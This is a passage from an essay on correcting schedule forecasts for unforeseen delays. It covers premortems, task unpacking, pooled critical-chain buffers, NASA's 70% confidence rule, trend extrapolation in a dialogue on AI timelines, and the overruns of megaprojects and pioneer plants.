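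Even the most pessimistic of these plans allows at most one two-year delay per stage, a limit real reactors did not have. A planner could allow longer or repeated delays until the results matched the record, but would then be relying on the first view's evidence. Without a record, it's hard to know whether unnamed problems double the risk or raise it by only a tenth.

### Finding more obstacles

A planner can reduce the need for a reserve by naming more risks in advance. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, team members imagine that the project has already failed, and each writes down the reasons before the group compares lists. The idea draws on a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who found that people gave longer explanations of an event, with more concrete causes, when told that it had certainly happened than when told that it was only possible.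 This supports using premortems to find reasons for failure, but it doesn't show that the resulting schedules are accurate.

Direct evidence about schedules is mixed. *Backward planning* cites an experiment in which people predicted longer completion times after focusing on possible obstacles, and others in which telling people to consider problems or surprises made no difference. People who want to finish soon may dismiss an obstacle even after naming it. They seem more willing to take obstacles seriously when they imagine the task as an outside observer would. In the paper's own four experiments, people who planned backward from the finished task to the first step predicted later finishing times than people who planned forward. Their predictions were also less biased in the one experiment that checked actual finishing times.

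Another approach is to unpack a task, or break it into parts, before estimating the whole. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for gave longer estimates. Unpacking consistently reduced underestimation in Kruger and Evans's experiments.

Later studies found that the effect depends on which parts people think of. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. Students whose instructions mentioned the italics and boldface, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students who saw no list. Students whose instructions mentioned the awkward phonetic characters gave the longest estimates, but these were not significantly longer than the estimates without a list. A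 planner who lists only the easy parts of a project may therefore set a shorter schedule than one who lists no parts.

Unpacking can also make an estimate too high when it was already close. *Bigger Not Better*, by Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, tested unpacking on students' spending. For a week, students who made no list predicted they would spend $83 and spent $131, while those who first listed their purchases predicted $170 and spent $173. The predictions with a list were accurate on average even though students had foreseen only about half of their purchases, so a list doesn't have to name the right surprises to produce a good total. For a weekend, students without a list predicted $60 and spent $73, while those with a list predicted $117 and spent $79.

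Long-range forecasters have further reason to be cautious about unpacking. *Backward planning* cites Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* as evidence that unpacking helps less with tasks in the distant future. Huang's *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (2021) found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the bias among online workers.

### One buffer for the whole plan

Planners also have to decide where to put the extra time. If each task is padded separately, the schedule becomes very long, and time saved on one task often doesn't help the next. Workers may start late, knowing they have time, or hold on to finished work until its due date. Eliyahu Goldratt's 1997 book *Critical Chain* proposed pooling the padding instead.

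The planner first estimates two durations for each task, one it has about an even chance of meeting and a safer one. The critical chain is the longest sequence of tasks, given that the same people or machines can't do two jobs at once. The planner schedules these tasks at their shorter durations and puts a single buffer at the end. Smaller buffers go wherever a side branch joins the chain, which reduces merge bias. During the work, managers compare the share of the buffer used with the share of the chain completed.

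A common formula for the size of the buffer takes the padding of each task, which is its safe duration *S* minus its short duration *M*, and calculates the root of the sum of the squares:

buffer = √[(*S*₁ − *M*₁)² + (*S*₂ − *M*₂)² + … + (*S*ₙ − *M*ₙ)²].

Each of the invented plant's five stages has an 80% chance of taking two years. To be 90% sure of each stage, a planner must allow four years, so the plan takes 20 years, including two years of padding per stage. If the planner pools the padding into one shared buffer, the buffer is √(5 × 2²) = √20, or about 4.5 years. The plan then takes 14.5 years, and the plant has a 94% chance of opening by then. Pooling saves 5.5 years because it's very unlikely that all five stages will go wrong.

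The formula fails when stages share a cause of delay. If all five slipped together, the plant would need the whole ten years of padding. It also fails for long chains of tasks that are more likely to run late than early. For 100 two-week tasks, each with a 20% chance of a two-week delay, the formula gives a buffer of 20 weeks. The average total delay is 40 weeks, and the buffer has less than a 1% chance of being enough.

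### NASA's 70% rule

NASA applies these ideas to whole missions. In 2006 its administrator told the agency to budget projects at a 70% confidence level, according to the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017). The policy originally covered only cost. In 2009 the agency adopted the joint confidence level, the probability that a project will both stay within its target cost and finish by its target date (NASA 2012).

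The joint condition makes the rule stricter. If a mission had a 70% chance of meeting its budget and a 70% chance of meeting its date, and the two were independent, it would have a 49% chance of meeting both. But delays and cost overruns tend to occur together, because a project that runs late has to pay its staff for longer. Analysts include this in the simulation by making some costs grow with each task's duration. The joint chance would then be between 49% and 70%, so reaching 70% requires a later date, a larger budget or both.

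NASA sets the commitment after a mission's preliminary design review, before building starts. NASA's rule is to budget at the 70% level, and managers must justify a lower one. The project receives funding for at least the 50% level, and NASA can hold the difference outside the project's budget. Bitten (2017) traces the 70% to the earlier policy and says NASA chose the 50% to give projects an even chance. Bitten and Hunt (2017) simulated different sets of missions and found that the current policy works best for NASA's traditional mix, but that the best level for a single mission can be quite different. The planner of one plant therefore can't assume that 70% is the right level.

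Headquarters can also move money more easily than time. The National Academies explain that if one mission stays within its 50% budget, the agency can spend the unused reserve on another that is in trouble. But if a mission finishes six months early, the agency can't give those months to a late one.

The lunar version of SpaceX's Starship shows how a 70% date can differ from a target. SpaceNews reported that in December 2023 NASA committed to having the lander ready by February 2028, while its target for the landing mission was September 2026. By early 2026 the lander's main demonstrations were more than a year behind schedule. The delay had not yet changed the commitment date, and NASA was planning the first landing for early 2028.

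### What happened to NASA's schedules

Researchers disagree about whether the rule has made NASA's dates more reliable. Prince compared 13 missions that had a joint confidence level with 25 that did not. Between the preliminary design review and launch, schedules grew by an average of 29.1% for missions that had one and 27.7% for those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* that the policy had reduced both cost and schedule growth.

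Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Prince started from each project team's own estimate at the design review, while Lang and colleagues started from the initial baseline. NASA uses the simulation results to set its commitment, so the commitment can be more reliable even if the teams are as optimistic as before. For 13 missions, Prince found that costs grew by an average of 20.4% from the teams' estimates but only 4.5% from the commitments.

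Better results since 2006 may also have other causes. The National Academies credit several reforms, including independent cost estimates and closer monitoring. They also report that the average number of critical technologies in the projects that GAO assessed fell from 4.9 in 2009 to 2.3 in 2016. A project with fewer new technologies has fewer ways to go wrong. The improvement also didn't last. GAO (2019) found an average launch delay of about 13 months, the longest since its annual reviews began in 2009.

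In GAO's July 2026 assessment, only two of the 18 major projects in development had slipped in the past year, by one month each. The 18 projects' cumulative delay was 14 years, all from five of them: a quiet supersonic aircraft, a radar satellite built with India, the Orion crew capsule, the Roman space telescope and a solar electric propulsion system. Those five are 28% of the projects, close to the 30% that a 70% rule would imply. But most of the others haven't finished, so more could still run late. Of the four that finished during the review, one was three months early, and the other three were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late.

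The annual total is also a poor measure of progress. When the aircraft, the satellite and Orion leave the list next year, their removal will cut about 9.5 years of delay from the total, even if the remaining projects do no better.

NASA had given four of the late projects a new commitment date, and none has met it. Orion's date, for example, moved from April 2023 to May 2024, and it launched in April 2026. The satellite had already missed its second date, October 2024, when an investigation into a launch failure on a separate Indian mission delayed it from April to July 2025. Planners may easily leave that sort of outside event off a project's own list of risks. A 70% date also doesn't limit how late the other 30% of projects will be.

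### Guessed, used up or cut

Planners guess the inputs to a buffer, such as the 20% risk in each stage of the plant, but they can easily test how much a guess matters. If the true risk is 10%, the P50 is ten years and the P80 is twelve. If it's 40%, they are fourteen and sixteen. An error by a factor of two moves each date by two years, while the plan's original P80 is more than six years short of the one based on the nuclear record. In this example, shared causes and the limit on each delay matter more than the exact percentage. Planners can also publish the dates for several inputs, which they can't do when the padding is hidden inside each estimate.

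Another objection is that work expands to fill the time available, an observation from 1955 known as Parkinson's law. Prince's data are consistent with it, since no mission took less time than its team had estimated at the design review. But the same pattern would appear if launch dates were fixed and surprises caused delays more often than they saved time. GAO also reports a counterexample, the IMAP space probe, which launched in September 2025, three months before its committed date. The project had $22.2 million of development reserves left, which it kept for the probe's operations.

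The evidence on money is inconclusive for a different reason. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, notes the worry that managers are more likely to spend contingency if it's available. Park also found that average cost overruns on large UK projects fell from 38% to 5% after the government introduced reference class forecasting. But the budgets now included uplifts, so the smaller overruns don't show whether projects cost less. Keeping part of the buffer outside the project manager's control, as NASA does, is a reasonable precaution.

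Senior managers may also cut a buffer because it looks like idle time. They may do so once the design seems settled, even though an earlier National Academies review found that most cost growth in NASA's science missions came after the critical design review, when the detailed design is largely complete. Planners who expect cuts will ask for more than they need. If the planner of the invented plant wants fourteen years and expects to lose 20%, it is rational to request 17.5 years. The extra time then becomes hidden padding that nobody can check against the risks it is meant to cover.

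## Third view: extrapolate measured trends and add no extra delay

The first two views both correct a plan, but some forecasts don't contain one. A forecaster can extend a measured rate of progress without knowing which improvements will come next, and supporters of the third view think such a forecast needs no added delay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, argued for this view in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Erdil. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Cotra and Erdil both objected that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law.

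Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is essentially the planning fallacy, which affects forecasters who imagine a series of steps but not those who extend a measured trend. Nobody looking at a graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would halve its slope to allow for the unexpected.

### Obstacles already in the data

A measured rate already includes past delays. Suppose a machine's performance doubled five times in ten years but stalled for three of those years because of shortages and failed designs. Its average rate is 0.5 doublings a year. An engineer who left out the stalled years would calculate 0.71 doublings a year and would then need to add time for future stalls. A forecaster who uses 0.5 has already allowed for stalls as frequent as the past ones, so adding a buffer would count them twice.

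For example, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the cost of solar modules had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. That average includes the early 2000s, when costs strayed far from the trend.

Like supporters of the first view, a forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to assume that future obstacles will resemble past ones. The reference class is the technology's own history. That avoids arguments about which other projects are similar, but the history can't include a new kind of obstacle.

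Kokotajlo lengthened only the scenarios in which AI arrived soon, because they depended more on imagined steps, while the later ones depended more on trends. Kokotajlo could easily picture the technology arriving in 2025, two years away, and doubled that time to get a median of 2027. Kokotajlo also admitted to committing the planning fallacy by assuming that AI companies would take the fastest route. Kokotajlo thought this mistake justified adding a few years, because it concerned the work of turning computing power into useful systems rather than the amount of computing power required.

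### Adding three years or doubling

Kokotajlo suggested that the disagreement might stem from how each person corrects for unforeseen obstacles. Cotra and Erdil seemed to multiply the whole duration, while Kokotajlo's instinct was to "add three years". The two corrections give similar answers for short forecasts but very different ones for long forecasts.

| Original forecast | Add three years | Double it |
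|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 30 years | 33 years | 60 years |

For a two-year forecast, the choice between adding three years and doubling matters little, since adding three gives five years and doubling gives four. The two corrections are equal for a three-year forecast, but they differ by 27 years for a 30-year forecast.

A fixed addition makes sense if the forecaster has left out one piece of work whose length doesn't depend on how far away the forecast date is, such as adapting a finished technology to its users. A multiplier makes sense if obstacles turn up at a steady rate, because a longer project then meets more of them. In the stage-by-stage version of the invented ten-year plant, the average delay is two years over five stages, so a similar project with fifteen stages would have an average delay of six years. Reference class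 uplifts are percentages, so using them also assumes that delays grow with the length of the plan.

The reply to Kokotajlo, probably from Erdil, was that multiplying is the right default unless the forecaster has a strong field-specific reason to add a fixed amount. Kokotajlo's reason was the distinction between steps and trends. That is a good reason for leaving a trend alone, but it doesn't explain why the delays in the remaining steps should total about three years, and nobody in the dialogue offered data on that.

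### Surprises in both directions

Supporters of the third view often distinguish unknown unknowns from the planning fallacy, which only makes forecasts too early. Unknown unknowns can also speed things up, so these supporters think forecasters should widen the forecast on both sides rather than move the date later.

People who have built roads or launched consumer products tend to find this view implausible, since nearly all the surprises they remember caused delays. One answer is that a construction plan assumes the work will go smoothly, so surprises are much more likely to put it behind schedule than ahead. A trend reflects average progress over both good and bad years, so a surprise can push the result above or below it.

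Widening the uncertainty equally in both directions can still make some estimates later. Suppose a trend points to ten years, but the true rate is equally likely to be half the measured rate, the measured rate or double it. The technology would then take twenty, ten or five years. The median is still ten years, but the mean is 11.7, because halving the rate adds ten years while doubling it removes only five. This difference matters to somebody who pays for each year of waiting, but not to somebody who only needs the date by which the technology has an even chance of arriving.

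Cotra raised a related objection that applies to short forecasts. When the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubts about almost any point favour "longer", because there is little room for an earlier date. Asked why the same wouldn't be true of twenty years, Cotra answered that there are many more examples of large, difficult changes across a whole society in twenty years than in four. So the case for expecting surprises to balance out is weakest when the forecast date is very close.

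### How the error of a trend grows

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong a trend forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's value is last year's value plus a steady change plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is the shock, which has a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. After a bad year the technology continues from its new, worse position and doesn't spring back to the old line. The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The error has two parts, the shocks that accumulate over those years and the mistake in the estimated rate, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The variance of the error is

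*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the estimated rate. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty is about the rate.

Suppose the ten-year estimate in the plan came from a trend instead of from five stages. The technology must improve 32-fold, or five doublings, and has been improving by 0.5 doublings a year. The yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the forecaster has ten years of data.

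| Years ahead | Expected progress | Typical error from shocks alone | Typical error including the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 doubling | 0.7 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| 10 | 5 doublings | 1.6 doublings | 2.2 doublings |
| 30 | 15 doublings | 2.7 doublings | 5.5 doublings |

The example is noisy, but not unusually so. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was about half the yearly improvement for transistors, about equal to it for DNA sequencing and about one and a half times as large for solar modules.

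These are errors in the level of the technology at a given date. To get errors in the date, the planner asks when the random walk first reaches five doublings. If *d* is the number of doublings needed and the rate is known,

mean = *d*/*μ* = 5/0.5 = 10 years, and

standard deviation = √(*dK*²/*μ*³) = √(5 × 0.25/0.125) = √10 ≈ 3.2 years.

The mean is exactly ten years, the same as the straight-line forecast, so shocks add no delay on average. But they spread out the possible dates, and the table compares that spread with the answers from the other two views.

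| Basis for the ten-year forecast | Chance of arriving in ten years | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, rate known exactly | 56% | 9.5 years | 12.4 years | 14.2 years |
| Trend, rate estimated from ten years of data | 54% | 9.5 years | 14.3 years | 18.4 years |
| Plan with named risks, independent stages | 33% | 12 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| Record of nuclear projects | at most 10% | 14.0 years | 20.4 years | 24.5 years |

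The P50 is slightly under ten years because the late arrivals are more spread out than the early ones. The third view therefore gives the earliest median of the three, but its P80 is later than the plan's because the rate is uncertain. A forecaster who adds no delay to the median should still publish late dates.

### Testing the error formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer, by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. At each date they calculated the rate of cost change from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

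The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by letting each year's shock partly carry over into the next. In the invented example, doubling the squared errors would raise the standard deviation of the arrival date from 3.2 to about 4.5 years.

For horizons of up to 11 years, progress showed no significant tendency to be slower or faster than forecast. Beyond that, it was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this. These results are fairly direct support for adding no delay when extrapolating a trend ten years ahead, but weaker support for doing so over thirty years.

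The choice of technologies makes the result look better than a forecaster should expect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had. A forecaster in the middle of a promising decade can't be sure that the technology's full record will show significant improvement.

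They also forecast future solar module prices. They expected prices to keep falling about 10% a year from $0.82 a watt in 2013, with roughly a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price. The trend implies a price of about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives an inflation-adjusted price of $0.26 for that year, so costs had fallen slightly faster than the trend.

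### Energy forecasts that were too pessimistic

Forecasters who don't trust a trend can also underestimate progress, as happened with solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate. On average they had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At 2.6% a year, they would have taken about 62 years to fall as far as they did in those ten.

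Many of these models included a learning trend, but modellers had added limits on how fast solar could spread and floors on its cost, partly to keep the models from producing implausibly rapid growth. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. The limits and floors acted like an allowance for unforeseen obstacles, and they made the projections less accurate. However, modellers did not intend the projections as forecasts, so the projections are imperfect evidence of what they would have predicted if asked.

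*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* is a fairer test, because it compares trend methods with experts' own estimates for the same six energy technologies. The researchers made forecasts from various past dates and checked them against 2019 costs. The trend methods' medians were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The researchers think this was probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. This supports the claim that surprises can speed up progress as well as delay it.

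Battery prices also fell faster than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper on electric trucks, cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. The evidence against adding delay comes mostly from technologies like solar modules and batteries, which factories make in huge numbers. The invented plant belongs with nuclear plants, which are built one site at a time, and its planner has no steadily improving rate to extend.

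### Widening a forecast with its past errors

A forecaster who doesn't trust a formula can base the width of the range on errors in past forecasts. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, examined such errors for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. The usual bell curve did not fit the extreme outcomes. Triangular distributions, which NASA's schedule simulations typically use, did even worse because they give no probability to anything outside their end points.

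Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, found similar overconfidence in population projections and in repeated measurements of the same physical quantities. Shlyakhter proposed giving large errors an exponential distribution, which shrinks more slowly than a bell curve, and setting its slope from past errors. Under a bell curve, the chance of an error larger than three standard deviations is about 0.3%. If the chance instead fell as e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the number of stated standard deviations, it would be about 5%.

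In a second method, the forecaster collects earlier forecasts made in the same way, ranks their errors at each horizon and puts the same spread around the new forecast. The errors must come from real forecasts or hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies showing that the scatter of old data around a fitted line gives ranges that are too narrow.

Suppose that for the middle 80% of past ten-year forecasts, the technology took between 70% and 160% of the forecast time to arrive. The range for the invented ten-year trend is then seven to sixteen years. If the median technology took 120% of the forecast time, the planner should also move the median to twelve years, and the method becomes reference class forecasting applied to trends. Adding no extra delay therefore assumes that technologies have not typically arrived later than forecast, which a forecaster can check, at least at horizons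 where enough old forecasts exist.

### When trends bend

Some cost trends slow down because part of the cost isn't falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts and found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the remaining costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, had not fallen in almost three decades. They think larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the costs that don't fall make up more of the total, so they expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, and they forecast no floor.

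Extrapolating a measured trend can be badly misleading. Suppose half of a technology's cost halves every two years and the other half never changes. The total falls by 25% in the first two years, and a forecaster who extends that rate expects the cost after ten years to be 24% of its starting level. It will actually be 52%. The forecaster would also expect the cost to fall to a third of its starting level in about eight years, but it will never fall below half.

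In 2022, Way and colleagues, including Farmer, knew of no evidence for cost floors and did not use them. The earlier modellers had assumed their floors, but Baumgärtner and Farmer based theirs on the record of a component that had stopped improving. Such a record is a better reason to correct a trend than a general feeling that things take longer than expected.

Growth can also slow as a market fills up. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036 if they kept spreading at their current rates, so growth must slow before then. Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts costs by a fixed percentage, so costs fall more slowly when production growth slows. The general form of Moore's law makes costs depend on time instead. The two laws fit past data about equally well because production has mostly grown exponentially, but their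 forecasts diverge when growth slows. For solar in 2050, Moore's law gives about $8 per megawatt-hour and Wright's law gives $12 to $15. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting the curve that growth follows as it levels off, so forecasters can't easily estimate from the data when growth will slow.

Progress can also speed up. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of space launches, a statistical test suggests that progress has been faster since about 2010. The study's main forecast uses the growth in launched payload since 2010, and its alternative forecasts use windows of ten and thirty years. Forecasters have to use judgment to choose the window, and also to choose the model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that different but defensible ways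 of modelling progress give materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

The AI trend in the dialogue has a similar weak point. Computing power for training had grown quickly partly because companies were increasing their spending from a low starting point. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would need new data centres and chip factories. In Erdil's typical scenario, supply constraints made further growth difficult after five to ten years. Both were identifying a cause of past growth that could not continue at the same rate, rather than adding a general allowance for surprises.

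Erdil also doubted the whole approach, and gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, Erdil saw no other clear path to the technology and expected a much longer wait. The invented trend gives an 80% chance of arrival within 12.4 years if the rate is known. Suppose the planner thinks there is only a 50% chance that the trend is the right model, and that otherwise the chance of arrival by then is 20%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%, so the P50 moves from 9.5 years to 12.4.

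### Deciding which level counts

A forecaster can get a date from a trend only after choosing the level that counts as arrival. For solar power, that level can be a price in dollars. For AI that can do remote jobs, the forecaster must first judge how much computing power such an AI would need, or what test score it would have to reach. Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same model of growth in computing power, but their forecasts differed by nine years, in large part because Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was lower by a few factors of ten.

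Surprises can upset this judgment just as they can upset a plan. Cotra admitted that, since 2020, she had been consistently wrong about how well impressive lab results would translate into economic value. Such misjudgments can also make a date too late, since Cotra and Erdil both later moved their forecasts earlier as AI improved faster than they had expected. Erdil recalled, second-hand, an older forecast that was too early, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that AI would match the human brain by around 2010. If AI did so in 2037, close to Cotra's median at the time, it would have taken 49 years instead of Moravec's 22. Cotra still thought Moravec's reliance on computing power had held up very well.

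In the invented trend, which runs at 0.5 doublings a year, each extra doubling the target needs adds two years, whatever the length of the original forecast. Adding three years is therefore the right correction if the planner set the target one and a half doublings too low, while doubling the forecast is right if the rate is really 0.25 doublings a year. A planner can check for these two errors separately, by comparing the rate with longer records and by asking people who use the technology what it still can't do.

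## Megaprojects: how late they finish and why that is disputed

How much time a forecaster should add depends on how late past projects finished and why. Researchers have studied both questions for large construction projects, but still disagree about why these projects finish late. They usually define a megaproject as one that costs at least $1 billion, although most of their datasets also include smaller projects.

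### Late and over budget

Researchers have recorded costs more often than dates. The UK government's 2020 transport update has schedule data on 639 rail, road, bridge, tunnel and building projects worldwide, and cost data on 1,598. The table gives their overruns measured from the full business case, when sponsors formally decide to build.

| Project type | Projects with schedule data | Schedule overrun: mean, median, 80th percentile | Projects with cost data | Cost overrun: mean, median, 80th percentile |
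|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 28%, 20%, 61% | 355 | 30%, 19%, 60% |
| Roads | 340 | 20%, 11%, 57% | 977 | 22%, 16%, 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17%, 4%, 40% | 117 | 28%, 20%, 62% |
| Buildings | 112 | 32%, 5%, 68% | 149 | 44%, 13%, 84% |

Six or seven projects in ten finished late. The median delay was modest, but the slowest projects were very late. For example, half the bridges and tunnels overran their schedules by 4% or less, while one in five overran by more than 40%. The means exclude the most extreme 5% of projects at each end, so they understate the effect of the worst delays.

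Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays. Rail projects exceeded their budgets and schedules by similar percentages, but the median bridge or tunnel went 20% over budget and opened only 4% late. For roads, delays had a longer tail than cost overruns.

Cost overruns also grew with a project's planned length, from about 13% for three-year projects to 30% for ten-year ones. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the type of project, and they found no relationship between overruns and budget size. These results don't justify budgeting for a higher percentage overrun just because a project is long or expensive.

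Dams and power plants tend to run later than transport projects. Cantarelli and colleagues cite mean schedule overruns of 23% for transport, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. The dam and hydroelectric figures come from separate studies of overlapping kinds of project, so the gap between them may partly reflect which projects each study sampled. Dams had a mean cost overrun of 96%, more than twice their schedule overrun. The Swiss study's nuclear projects had a median schedule overrun of 40% and an 80th percentile of 104%.

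Cantarelli and colleagues also report that Flyvbjerg and Gardner found in 2023 that mean cost overruns ranged from 1% to 238% across 25 types of project. A forecaster who mistook the highest figure for a schedule overrun would turn a ten-year plan into one of almost 34 years.

None of these samples was drawn at random from all large projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, acknowledge that their transport data are probably unrepresentative. They think the true overruns are larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad projects have reason to withhold theirs. The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2023) warns that its benchmarks describe only the projects in its sample.

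### Announcement, business case or contract

The size of an overrun also depends on the baseline, the estimate with which the researcher compares the result. Suppose a government announces a railway in 2020 and promises to open it in 2030. When it approves the business case in 2023, the planned opening is 2033, and when it signs the main contract in 2026, the planned opening is 2036. The railway opens in 2038.

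| Baseline | Planned duration | Actual duration | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 2020 | 10 years | 18 years | 80% |
| Business case, 2023 | 10 years | 15 years | 50% |
| Contract, 2026 | 10 years | 12 years | 20% |

All three percentages are correct. The contract is the right baseline for judging the builders, and the business case shows whether the people who approved the railway had a reliable date. The 80% would matter most to a passenger who planned around the announcement.

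The choice of baseline is part of a long dispute. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the formal decision to build, because they want to know how well informed the decision makers were. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that this inflates overruns, and they prefer to measure from the budget at contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the real decision often comes long before the formal one, so measuring from it would show even larger overruns. They also cite a study by Love and others that measured from the contract and still found that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects went over budget.

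In the UK government's figures for rail, the 80th percentile of schedule overruns is 73% from the first outline of the business case, 78% from the next version and 61% from the full one. The median is 20% at all three stages. The first two 80th-percentile figures are exactly 12 and 17 percentage points higher than the last, and the gaps are the same for roads, for bridges and tunnels, and for buildings. The researchers probably applied one common adjustment to every type, so these figures are weak evidence about how rail schedules in particular improve with planning.

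Estimates of overruns also depend on how researchers clean their data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find that 86% of large transport projects go over budget, by an average of 28%. A 2016 study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found cost overruns in 65% of 51 projects that its researchers documented themselves, but in only 34% of 542 projects from a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that the institute removed 56 outliers from the database and assumed that projects without early cost data had no early overruns. Both choices would make overruns look smaller.

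A forecaster should therefore use overruns measured from the same project stage as the new estimate. Overruns measured from the contract stage would add too little time to a date given in a first announcement.

### What happens when the technology is new

The statistics so far don't separate the effect of new technology from that of building something large. The closest evidence on new technology is a RAND Corporation study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981). *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* was meant to help the US Department of Energy judge estimates for plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. Companies had built too few of those plants to analyse, so the researchers collected data on 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. The 34 participating companies helped choose the plants,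 and the researchers asked them not to pick any just because it had gone badly.

Forty of the plants had usable cost histories, with 106 estimates made at various stages. Merrow and colleagues adjusted for inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes in what or how much the plant would produce, then divided each estimate by the plant's final cost. Estimates from the research stage still averaged only 49% of the final cost. The average rose to 78% by the end of project definition, when engineers have outlined the plant and examined its site, and to 93% when the detailed engineering was nearly complete. The industry conventionally expected even the earliest estimates to be right on average and within about 40% either way.

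Company planners tended to blame outside events, but these accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall. Most of the rest followed from what the planners did not yet know. The researchers fitted this equation, in which *R* is the estimate as a share of the final cost:

*R* = 1.122 − 0.0030*N* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*S* + 0.0011*C* − *dD*.

*N* is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on technology not yet proven in commercial use. *I* is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had with impurities building up. *S* is the number of linked process steps, and *C* is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land and initial stocks, that the estimate includes. *D* measures project definition and runs from 2, for a plant with complete engineering and site work, to 8, for one with neither. Its coefficient *d* is 0.064 while the process is in research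 and development and 0.040 afterward.

For a hypothetical plant with six steps, an impurity rating of 3 and an estimate that includes one of the three items, the equation gives these values of *R*.

| Technology | Poorly defined project (*D* = 7) | Well-defined project (*D* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| All proven | 75% | 91% |
| Half the cost in new technology, development finished | 60% | 76% |
| Half the cost in new technology, still in development | 43% | not calculated |

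The well-defined conventional plant would cost about 10% more than its estimate, and the poorly defined plant still in development would cost about 2.3 times its estimate. The last cell is empty because no process in the data reached full project definition while still in development. In this example, making half the plant new lowers *R* by 15 percentage points, and leaving the project poorly defined lowers it by 16. Planners can define a project better by surveying the site and doing more engineering before they publish an estimate, but they can't make a new process familiar before building it.

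The equation explains 83% of the variation in *R*, and its predictions were within 10 percentage points for 83% of the estimates. But the researchers tested it on the same plants they derived it from, and several estimates often came from one plant. The engineers also rated the impurity problems after encountering them, so a planner at the research stage would have to guess the rating. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects and not to treat these coefficients as exact.

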